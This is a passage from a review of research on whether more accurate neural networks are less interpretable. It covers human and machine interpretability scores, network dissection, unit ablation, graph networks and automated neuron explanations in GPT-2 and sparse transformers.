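Confidence intervals show the same problem. The correlation of −0.60 between ImageNet accuracy and plausibility is compatible with true values from about −0.95 to 0.41. The correlation of 0.12 between grouping and localizability is close to zero, but its interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.85. Showing that two properties are unrelated requires a narrow interval close to zero, and none of these is narrow.

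The negative estimates for classification and segmentation do not establish a trade-off either, because the difference between foundation and supervised models could produce a negative correlation by itself. The foundation models are more accurate on ImageNet and less interpretable. Among the foundation models, accuracy explains little. DINOv2, SigLIP and CLIP have similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's localizability is about 8 points higher than the other two's. This comparison supports Colin and colleagues' view better than the lack of statistical significance does, because it shows that networks of similar accuracy can differ considerably in interpretability. It is consistent with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, in which the number of detectors fell sharply while accuracy stayed the same.

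The study cannot test the claim about depth, because all six transformers have 12 blocks. ViT-S, which is half as wide as ViT-B, scored lower on localizability and agreement but the same on plausibility. Colin and colleagues list the narrow range of sizes among their limitations and leave open whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist in larger models.

### Locality and coarse alignment

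Locality, the best predictor in the table, is how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on the heatmaps with a formula called Hoyer sparsity:

H = (√n − Σ|x| / √Σx²) / (√n − 1)

where x stands for the values of the heatmap's n pixels. Take a heatmap with only four pixels. If all the activity is in one of them, H is (2 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 1. If two pixels share it equally, H is about 0.59, and if all four do, H is 0. A feature active only on a dog's nose would have a high value, while one active over most of a forest scene would have a low value.

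It makes sense that people find concentrated features easier to understand, because there are fewer candidates for what the highlighted regions have in common. Part of the correlation could still come from how the features were scored. Localizability and locality use the same heatmaps, and plausibility uses crops centred on the heatmap's peak, which capture a small feature better than a diffuse one. But plausibility scores based on whole images gave nearly the same results, and agreement scores, which use neither heatmaps nor crops, also correlate with locality (0.82), though less strongly than the other two.

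Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on single units in 2023 and found no clear relationship. In seven convolutional networks, the correlation between a unit's score and the local contrast of its activation maps was between −0.24 and 0.14. Both results could be right, since a property can distinguish one network from another without distinguishing units within a network. The two studies also measured concentration differently, and the earlier one tested units instead of learned features. Still, the earlier result is a reason not to assume that more concentrated features within a network are more interpretable.

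DINOv3 offers some further support for locality. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 79.6 on localizability, compared with 71.0 for DINOv2. The two models differ in other ways, so the training objective may not be the cause.

The second predictor is how well a network's representation matches people's judgements of similarity. Coarse judgements are about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Fine judgements are about differences within a category, such as between two species of butterfly. Only alignment with coarse judgements correlated with interpretability, and the correlation was significant only for the THINGS dataset. Whether a network attended to the same parts of an image as people do made no clear difference to its interpretability.

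The positive results need the same caution as the negative ones. Colin and colleagues report 33 correlations between interpretability and other properties. Only the correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

Colin and colleagues describe the correlations as rank correlations, but for six networks without ties, the highest possible values are 1, 0.94, 0.89 and 0.83, so some of the published figures, such as 0.99, may be ordinary correlations. An exact test on ranks would raise the significance threshold from 0.81 to 0.89, and correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 would not reach it. They also point out that locality and coarse alignment may vary together across these six networks, so the data cannot show whether each contributes to interpretability separately.

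## An automated score applied to hundreds of models

The human studies covered only six and nine networks. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants in the forced-choice task with a program and used it to evaluate 835 networks. They call the program's result the machine interpretability score. The more accurate networks tended to score lower.

### How the program chooses

The program gets the same images that a person would and compares them using DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. DreamSim turns each image into a vector and measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

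Let E₊ and E₋ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, q₊ and q₋ the strongly and weakly activating new images, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new image and a set of nine examples. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each new image, subtract its similarity to the weak examples from its similarity to the strong ones. This gives Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋) and Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋).
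2. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and α sets how confident the program is.
3. Average p over 20 tasks with different images for the same unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues give α as 0.16. Taken literally, that would limit the score to about 0.65, because Δ₊ − Δ₋ can be at most 4. They report much higher scores, so they presumably divided by 0.16 instead of multiplying.

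Suppose a unit responds to red. The red barn has a similarity of 0.50 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, and the green field has 0.25 and 0.35. Then Δ₊ is 0.20, Δ₋ is −0.10, and p = σ(0.30/0.16), or about 0.87.

The formula also shows that the program can choose by elimination, as people can. If both new images are equally similar to the strong examples, those two terms cancel and leave

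Δ₊ − Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₋) − s(q₊, E₋).

This is positive whenever the weakly activating images resemble one another. In the example it is 0.05, which gives a probability of 0.58 without any contribution from the strong examples. The score therefore has the same baseline problem that Colin and colleagues found in the human task.

For each unit, Zimmermann and colleagues took the 200 most and 200 least activating images in ImageNet's training set. They used the 180 most extreme images from each group as examples and the other 20 as new images. Because all the images come from the extremes of a unit's responses, the score, like the easy version of the human task, provides little information about what moderate activity in a unit means.

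### Agreement with people

Zimmermann and colleagues had released the answers from their 2023 experiment so that researchers could develop automated measures. The program has only one adjustable number, α, which they set using 5% of the 767 units in that dataset. Across all the units, the correlation between the program's scores and people's was 0.80. Each human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers. In a simulation of that noise, the highest expected correlation was 0.82, so the program does about as well as these data can show.

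The correlation for whole networks was 0.98, which is less impressive than it sounds. It covers 14 conditions because two of the nine networks were tested in several versions of the experiment. The harder versions probably widened the range of scores, whereas the nine networks scored close together on the standard task. A high correlation between networks is also evidently easy to get here, since Zimmermann and colleagues got 0.98 with LPIPS, an older similarity model whose correlation with people was only about 0.5 for single units.

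A test on new units is more convincing. From the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that nobody had tested, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring units averaged 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers then tested 236 new participants on these units. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on units picked at random. Their performance had a correlation of 0.85 with the program's scores.

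*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) provides some evidence that the score measures more than success at this one task. In four vision networks, units with higher scores tended to have activations that correlated more strongly with those of their best match in each of the other three networks. The relationship was weaker in language models. In recordings from two macaques, it was positive but not statistically significant (r = 0.16 and 0.14).

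### Accuracy across 835 networks

Scoring every unit of a network takes less than an hour on one graphics processor. Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million units, and estimate that a human study of the same size would cost over a billion dollars. Nearly all the networks come from timm, a public library of vision models, and all were trained on ImageNet, at least in the final stage of training.

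The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average score is about −0.5 (the paper's text gives −0.50 and its chart −0.54). With 835 networks, chance is not a plausible explanation, even though the networks are far from independent (more than a dozen are versions of ResNet-50).

Accuracy still leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. If the relation is roughly linear, a correlation of −0.54 means that accuracy explains 0.54², or 29%, of the variance. The spread of scores among equally accurate networks would then be √(1 − 0.29), or 84%, of the spread among all 835.

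The differences between networks are also small. Their average scores range from about 0.80 to 0.91, so only networks at opposite ends of the ranking differ by 10 percentage points, which Zimmermann and colleagues had treated as the smallest difference of practical relevance.

GoogLeNet, from 2014, has the highest average score. Of the nine networks in the human study, the two vision transformers and ConvNeXt score lowest. The paper doesn't name the lowest-scoring network overall, but networks whose scores vary widely across units generally have low averages. The four with the most variation are ResMLP and GMixer models, which use neither convolution nor attention to combine information across the image.

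Zimmermann and colleagues also list the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and score. The table shows six of the ten. (Two of the others have scores of 0.985 and 0.39, which are outside the survey's range and must be misprints.)

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.0% | 0.904 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalization | 81.2% | 0.901 |
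| EVA-02 small | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| ViT-B with 8-pixel patches | 85.8% | 0.871 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 88.1% | 0.864 |

Choosing EVA-02 over GoogLeNet would gain 16.5 points of accuracy and lose less than 2 points of interpretability. So even if more accurate networks are less interpretable on average, a designer who considers both properties can avoid most of the loss in interpretability, at least up to about 86% accuracy.

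### What could produce a negative correlation

Surveying hundreds of models does not remove confounding, which could produce the whole correlation by itself. Newer designs are usually more accurate, and they differ from older ones in their layers, training data and training methods. Units in linear layers score highest on average, followed by those in convolutional layers, batch normalization and layer normalization, which is common in transformers. A network's average score therefore depends partly on its mix of layers.

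Dreyer and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. On their own automated measures, vision transformers usually scored lower than convolutional networks, but so did smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. Accuracy and interpretability could therefore rise together among convolutional networks and still correlate negatively when transformers are included. But GoogLeNet and ResNet-34 have high machine interpretability scores, which is a reason to doubt that the same pattern holds for that measure. Comparing the survey's many versions of ResNet-50 would help, since they share an architecture, but Zimmermann and colleagues don't report that comparison.

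Elimination could also produce a negative correlation if it works less well for more accurate networks. Suppose the strong examples reveal the answer in 57% of tasks for both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. With their baselines from the human task, the scores would be 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.600 = 82.8% and 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.536 = 80.0%. The baselines alone would account for this 2.8-point difference, which is a quarter of the survey's range. If transformers generally have low baselines and high accuracy, the correlation would be negative even if people understood all the networks equally well.

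Researchers could measure the baselines of all 835 networks by rerunning the program with uninformative examples, which would be easy now that no participants are needed. Colin and colleagues found correlations of similar size with ImageNet accuracy in tasks that don't allow elimination. This suggests that baselines may not fully explain the correlation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only six transformers.

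Another check would be to use a score that gives more weight to strongly activating images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces one, the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. But automated scores can disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), DINO's original units scored higher on this measure than the features of a sparse autoencoder, while a score that uses a language model to explain and simulate the features gave the opposite order.

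The best units score about 0.95 in nearly every network. Average scores differ mainly because some networks have many more units near 0.5, the level of guessing. For example, if three-quarters of a network's units average 0.91 and the rest average 0.55, the overall average is 0.82, so a quarter of the units can account for most of the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking. These low-scoring units would produce a negative correlation with accuracy only if more accurate networks had more of them, and we would still need to know why they did. The distinction matters to researchers because a low average may come from some units they should avoid rather than from all units being slightly harder to understand.

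### One network during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet and scored it after every pass. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined while accuracy kept rising. The project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), describes the decline as monotonic. Architecture and data were fixed, so differences between designs cannot explain these changes.

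Most of the early rise came from layers far from the input, while the earliest layers did not improve at first. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network begins with simple features such as colours and basic shapes, which are quick to learn and easy to recognise, and later replaces them with more complex ones. A unit that detects blue, for example, would help a little with recognising fish. This account fits the images for some of the units whose scores fell most, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis.

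In AlexNet, the number of concept detectors rose with accuracy during training. The two findings are compatible because the measures capture different properties. A layer in which each unit responded to a single colour could do very well on the forced-choice task, but network dissection would count at most 11 concepts in it.

This is the best evidence that a network can become more accurate and less interpretable at the same time, but it comes from one training run. Elimination may also contribute. If a unit responds to red and its least activating images are all blue, the blue image is easy to rule out, but ruling images out may become harder as units respond to more complex things.

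### Layer position, width and network depth

Averaged over many networks, scores start high near the input, fall over the first fifth of the layers, rise steadily, and drop again in the last tenth. Layers that are wide compared with others of the same type in the same network also tend to score higher. Zimmermann and colleagues report strong correlations for both patterns, but they calculated them from the averages of layers grouped by position or width, which removes most of the variation between layers. They give the correlations for individual layers in an appendix.

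| Property and layer type | Correlation of group averages | Correlation of individual layers |
|---|---|---|
| Position, convolutional and linear | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Position, batch normalization | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Position, layer normalization | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Position, group normalization | −0.19 | −0.08 |
| Width, convolutional and linear | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Width, batch normalization | 0.41 | 0.06 |

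Position therefore accounts for about 15% of the variance between individual layers at most, and width for about 7%.

Superposition would explain an effect of width, and Zimmermann and colleagues take their result as a hint that designers could make networks more interpretable by adding width instead of layers. They also warn that width may be confounded with layer position, since later layers are wider in many convolutional networks, including ResNets. Changing the width of a whole network is a separate test, and Casper and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it.

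Sparse autoencoders gave mixed results. For a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 0.912, the dictionary features scored about the same. For a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 0.854, a dictionary with ten times as many features reached 0.922. That gain is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 835 networks, and it came from describing the same layer in a different basis.

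The survey does not analyze network depth, but it includes ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, each trained with three recipes labeled a1, a2 and a3. Comparing the three networks within each recipe would come close to the missing depth experiment, and Zimmermann and colleagues have already scored all nine networks.

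## Comparing layers and units within one network

The layers and units of one network share the same training data, design and accuracy, so comparing them avoids much of the confounding in comparisons between networks. Researchers have asked whether layers farther from the input are more interpretable, and whether the units people find easiest to interpret are also the ones that help a network answer correctly.

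### The human check, layer by layer

Bau and colleagues ran the rater check on all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places205, not just the last. The raters judged labels from two sources without knowing which source each came from. Some labels came from network dissection, and the others were short phrases that three people had written for each unit after looking at the image patches that activated it most. A unit counted as interpretable if raters agreed with its human-written phrase.

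| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases accepted | Dissection labels accepted | Colour and texture units | Object, part and scene units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% | 98 | 26 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% | 108 | 137 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% | 91 | 158 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% | 35 | 151 |

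(The last two columns come from the breakdown by Zhou and colleagues and omit a few material units.)

All three percentages are highest in the fifth layer, though none rises steadily. Together, the second and fourth columns show that network dissection gave an acceptable label to about 22% of all units in the first layer and 54% in the fifth.

Later layers may really be more interpretable, or Broden's labels may just suit them better. Most of the labels are for objects and scenes, and none are for edges. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the colour and texture labels describe only a minority of first-layer units well.

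The share of dissection labels that raters accepted rose by 34 percentage points from the first layer to the fifth. Roughly 21 of those points come from better labels within each type of unit, and the other 13 from the shift towards object units. If the fifth layer had kept its own acceptance rate for each type but had the first layer's mix of colour, texture and object units, raters would have accepted about 58% of its labels. The estimate is rough because the fifth layer has only 12 colour units and 23 texture units.

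The human phrases don't depend on Broden, and they also fit best in the fifth layer. This supports the view that later layers are clearer, but phrases have a similar bias because they favor things people have words for, such as beds, over features like a faint edge at 30 degrees. The machine interpretability score, which doesn't use words, starts high near the input and dips before it rises, so AlexNet's first layer may be easier to understand than the table suggests.

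### Detectors across the layers of larger networks

Zhou and colleagues also dissected selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365, and charted the number of unique detectors and the detector ratio for each layer. In all three, as in AlexNet, the later layers had more object and scene detectors.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives exact counts for two layers of VGG-16. These counts are not comparable with those from 2017 because the 2020 study used 1,825 concepts, a looser activation threshold, and a segmentation network instead of hand-drawn outlines.

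| Layer of VGG-16 | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours | Total | Detector ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 70 | 0.14 |
| Last convolutional | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 | 93 | 0.18 |

The number of objects nearly doubles over two layers, while the number of parts falls slightly. Both layers have 512 units, so width cannot explain the difference.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from their charts that "higher network depth encourages the emergence of visual concepts with higher semantic complexity", but this is an effect of a layer's position within the network.

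Even the effect of layer position depends on what the network does. Bau, Zhu and their co-workers also dissected a network that generates pictures of kitchens by turning random numbers into pixels over 15 convolutional layers. The layer that matched the most objects and parts was in the middle, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts.

### The opposite trend in graph networks

A graph neural network takes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each layer updates every node using information from its neighbours, so after ten layers a unit's value at one atom can depend on atoms ten bonds away. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) adapted network dissection to these networks. Their datasets include MUTAG, which consists of molecules that may or may not cause mutations,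 and Reddit-Binary, which consists of online threads that are either discussions or questions and answers.

Their basic concepts include "is oxygen", "is next to a carbon" and "has exactly three neighbours", which a search combines with AND, OR and NOT. On a single graph, a unit's score for a concept is

score = IoU × (activation inside the concept / total activation)

Suppose a unit's values on six atoms are 4, 4, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the first three atoms count as active. If the concept covers the first, second and fourth atoms, the IoU is 2/4 and the share of activation inside the concept is 8/10, so the score is their product, 0.4. The unit's score for a concept is the average over all graphs, and its interpretability is its highest score for any concept. On MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, most units scored nearer to 0.5 than to 0 or 1.

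In ten-layer networks, average interpretability was lower in later layers on both datasets. The final layer also usually scored lower than that of a three-layer network. This comparison is close to the depth experiment that is missing for image classifiers. The result contradicts the 2017 claim about depth but fits the claim about accuracy, because the ten-layer networks were both less accurate and less interpretable. Xuanyuan and colleagues suspect that the cause is over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing with neighbours makes all the nodes look alike.

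The choice of concepts could also produce the decline across layers. The basic concepts cover nothing beyond a node's neighbours and their neighbour counts, which may be enough to describe a unit in the first layer but not one in the tenth. Broden has the opposite imbalance, with concepts better suited to later layers than to early ones. In both cases, the trend across layers matches the imbalance in the concepts.

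Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks for 1 to 400 passes through the data. Longer training generally made the final layer less interpretable. On MUTAG, a network trained for 400 passes had the same test accuracy as one trained for 100 but was much less interpretable. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 passes with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability dropped sharply while accuracy barely changed.

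Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest there may be a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their results are more consistent with long training reducing interpretability, since interpretability declined most clearly after accuracy had stopped improving.

### Explaining units with formulas

Network dissection gives each unit one label, which can be misleading. In a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, it labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas found that the unit responds to sports grounds in general, except football fields. A formula of ten concepts, including "bullring", "pitch", "tennis court" and "NOT football field", raised the IoU to 0.17.

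Their method finds such formulas by a step-by-step search. It starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then extends each of them with another concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and again keeps the ten best. For example, the formula for one unit is

(water OR river) AND NOT blue

which describes a unit that responds to water unless the water is blue. Across the 512 units of the last convolutional layer, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten.

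Some of this gain is automatic, because the search can keep a shorter formula if a longer one fits no better. A good fit also doesn't guarantee that a unit has one meaning, since "ears OR headlights" would fit a unit that responds to both. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

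Mu and Andreas compared these scores with the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activate each unit. For scenes, the network was more accurate on inputs that activate better-explained units, but the correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation between units. The relationship was reversed, with a correlation of −0.60, for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

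The concepts available for describing units explain why the sign changed. For scenes, they were mostly objects, parts and types of place, which are good evidence of what a photograph shows; an oven, for example, suggests a kitchen. For sentences, they were parts of speech, 2,000 common words and the share of words the two sentences have in common. One unit responded mainly when this share was above 75%, and it made the network more likely to answer that the second sentence follows from the first. But "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" share all their words, and neither follows from the other. Describing units that detect better evidence would require concepts missing from the list.

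As this account predicts, with longer formulas the positive correlation for scenes grew stronger and the negative correlation for sentences grew weaker. A richer list for sentences might weaken the negative correlation further or even reverse it.

In the graph networks, Xuanyuan and colleagues measured how closely each unit's activity tracked the network's error. Activity in more interpretable units was associated with correct predictions on MUTAG and, more weakly, on Reddit-Binary. The units that contributed most to distinguishing the classes had moderate interpretability scores, around 0.5.

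None of these correlations shows that a unit causes the network to answer correctly. For example, a unit that detects beds is active mainly on photographs of bedrooms, but the network might recognise bedrooms just as well without it.

### Removing units

Researchers can test a unit's contribution by setting its output to zero and measuring how much performance drops. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) did this for units with different degrees of class selectivity, measured with the same index that Leavitt and Morcos later used. If the network's performance depended mostly on selective units, removing them should lower it the most.

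Removing more selective units did not reliably do more harm. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less harm. The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and later layers showed no relation. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) also found, in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, that selective units were not critical to generalization, although their outputs were relatively independent of those of other units in the layer.

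Selectivity for a class is different from matching a concept, and Morcos and colleagues note that they did not test whether units match concepts. They also measured harm as an average over all classes, which can hide large losses in single classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places365. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 percentage points in one class lowers the average by 0.06 points.

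The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% on at least one class. Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage somewhat, since some classes will do badly by chance. A unit's selectivity was a good predictor of its largest effect on a single class, and how well it matched a Broden concept was a weaker predictor. Both relations reversed for overall accuracy, where removing more selective or better-matched units did less damage.

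In the 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau, Zhu and their co-workers removed units in groups. They used training images to choose the units that mattered most for telling ski resorts from other scenes, and separate images to measure the effect of removing them. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on ski resorts (guessing gives 50%) | Accuracy across all 365 classes |
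|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

Each class depends on a small group of units, and in the ski-resort example people can recognise what those units respond to. But the researchers chose units for their importance and then looked at what they matched, so the result shows only that some important units are recognisable. Testing whether recognisable units are more important would require removing equal numbers of well-matched and poorly matched units.

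In one study, units important to many classes tended to match concepts better. This seems to conflict with the AlexNet result, where removing better-matched units reduced overall accuracy less. But the two studies used different networks, and a unit can rank among the four most important for many classes without having a large effect on overall accuracy.

### From units to whole networks

Even if every network relied mainly on recognisable units, networks with more of them would not have to be more accurate. In AlexNet, removing a unit that detected beds harmed recognition of bedrooms, but rotating a whole layer eliminated most of its concept detectors and left the network able to give exactly the same answers. The next layer can still use a unit's information after a rotation spreads it over other units, whereas removing the unit destroys that information.

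*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) allows a broader definition, under which any single number computed from the input can be a unit, including a weighted sum of neurons. By that definition, the bed detector would still be a unit after the rotation, because some weighted sum of the new outputs equals its original output.

Layer position is another problem. Morcos and colleagues found that units in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet become more class-selective farther from the input. They suggest that this, together with differences in the number of units, could explain the link reported in 2017 between the number of detectors and accuracy on action40.

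To compare whole networks, the same researchers trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, varying the random starting weights, the order of the images and the learning rate, and then removed units in random order. Contrary to what the ski-resort experiment might suggest, the five networks that generalized best withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst. Across another 192 networks with different training settings, the rank correlation between robustness to removal and test accuracy was 0.914.

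Morcos and colleagues explain this by arguing that a network needs more of its capacity to memorise its training images than to learn a general rule, so losing any one unit is more likely to destroy something a memorising network uses. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, were indeed more fragile. A few units can therefore be vital to recognising ski resorts in one network, even though the networks that generalise best tend to depend least on individual units.

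## Evidence from language models

Language models predict the next word of a text. Text has no regions to outline, so researchers measure interpretability in other ways. Some test whether a short description of a unit predicts its activity, and others count the parts of a model that a task depends on.

### Scoring a unit by its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced an automated method at OpenAI that uses one language model to explain another. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe how it works:

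1. The subject model reads 50,000 passages, and a program records one unit's activation on every token (a word or part of a word).
2. An explainer model sees the 20 passages that activate the unit most and writes a short description of what the unit responds to.
3. A simulator model sees only this description and some text, and predicts the unit's activation on each token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

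Suppose a unit's activations on the words "The dog saw a red ball" are 0, 9, 0, 0, 3 and 0. Given the description "dogs", the simulator predicts 10 for "dog" and 0 for every other word. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the activations, which is 0.94. If the unit's activation on "red" were also 9, the same predictions would score 0.63. Units that respond to several unrelated things therefore tend to score badly.

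The correlation shows whether a description predicts when a unit is active, but not what the unit does for the model. To test this, Bills and colleagues replaced the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the subject model's next-word probabilities changed:

score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with the unit's average activation)

A perfect description scores 1, and one that works no better than the unit's average scores 0. This test takes a lot of resources, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

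### Model size and layer position in GPT-2

Most of the descriptions were poor. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 units of the kind tested, and OpenAI's summary of the same title reports that the descriptions of just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. In layer 10 of the model's 48 layers, the average score was 0.147, even on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the unit.

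Scores were lower in later layers and for larger subject models. Atkinson and Feucht write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows, whereas the 2017 claim about depth suggests they should rise. The trend across layers is also the opposite of the one in AlexNet, where raters accepted the most descriptions in the last convolutional layer.

Larger models could score lower on average because they have more late layers. OpenAI suggests that the method works poorly for larger models "possibly because later layers are harder to explain". The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and the larger versions have more. If units averaged 0.3 in the first 12 layers of every model and 0.1 in all later ones, a 12-layer model would score 0.3 and a 48-layer model 0.15, even though the first 12 layers would be equally easy to explain in both.

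### How much depends on the explainer

The explainer's limits lowered the scores. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and scores rose slowly as the explainer became more capable. But these limits could explain the decline with model size only if GPT-4 did worse on the units of larger models, for instance because those units respond to more abstract patterns. Bills and colleagues' results don't rule this out. Repeating the comparison with a much stronger explainer would test it, since the gap between small and large models should shrink if this explanation is right.

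Another of their experiments shows that the explainer was only part of the problem. They searched layer 10 for directions that are easy to describe, by alternately describing a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. These directions had an average score of 0.718, almost five times the average for single units, so the same method could evidently produce good descriptions of directions that were easy to describe. Because the search favours such directions, we can't tell how much of the layer they cover.

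*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also gives reason for caution about small differences in these scores. It examines scores for sparse autoencoders of three sizes on each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It varies the source of the text, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions, and concludes that such choices dominate the variance in scores.

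Comparisons of dictionary features across model sizes give a mixed picture:

- *SAIF* (2025) looked for features related to following instructions. For Gemma-2-2B, a dictionary of about 16,000 features yielded almost nothing interpretable, and one of about 65,000 worked well. For the larger Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest dictionaries were enough.
- *FADE* (2025) found that descriptions fitted the features of larger dictionaries less well. One possible reason is that the features become narrower, so a slightly inaccurate description misses them completely. A lower score would then partly reflect more precise features.
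- Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* claims that four measures of interpretability improve with more training computation. But this is a company's account of its own models, which include a module designed to represent human concepts.

The SAIF result favours larger models, but it concerns features chosen for one purpose, so it is weak evidence about a typical feature. The choice of basis also affects any comparison of sizes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that randomly chosen dictionary features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, were easier to describe than randomly chosen units.

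### Sparse and dense models with equal loss

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran a much more controlled comparison in *Sparse Transformer*, training 35 small language models on the same children's stories, in the same order and from the same random seed. All the models have five layers, but they differ in the number of units per layer and in how many can be active at once. Each layer of the main sparse model has 8,192 units and, for each token, keeps the 8 strongest activations and sets the rest to zero.

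To score a unit, GPT-4o mini described it from the passages that activate it most, then used the description to classify 20 new passages. Half of these activated the unit, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives average scores for 100 randomly chosen units per model.

| Model | Units per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowest dense model | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
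| Dense model with the sparse model's loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense model with the sparse model's width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse model | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than a dense model with the same loss. Its relative lead is larger when scores are measured above chance, at 0.366 for the sparse model and 0.105 for the dense one.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so it plays the role that accuracy plays for image classifiers. When two models differ in both loss and interpretability, better prediction could be the cause of the difference in interpretability. These two models predict equally well, so better prediction can't explain why the descriptions of one model's units are far more useful than those of the other's. This agrees with the rotation experiment on AlexNet, but there researchers rotated a layer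 after training, while both models here are the product of ordinary training alone.

The sparse model has eight times as many units per layer as the dense model matched to it on loss. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scores only 0.667, although it predicts better than the sparse model. Width alone therefore can't explain the sparse model's score.

Among the three dense models, however, scores rise as the models become wider and more accurate. This matches the 2017 claim about accuracy, and superposition could explain it. But only the narrowest and widest dense models clearly differ, and with one training run per model we don't know how much scores vary by chance. Accuracy and interpretability may still rise together as a design gets wider, even if changing the design affects interpretability more and doesn't reduce accuracy.

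Sparsity does have a price at a fixed width. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width in multiples of 256 units and K is the number of units active at once. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out.

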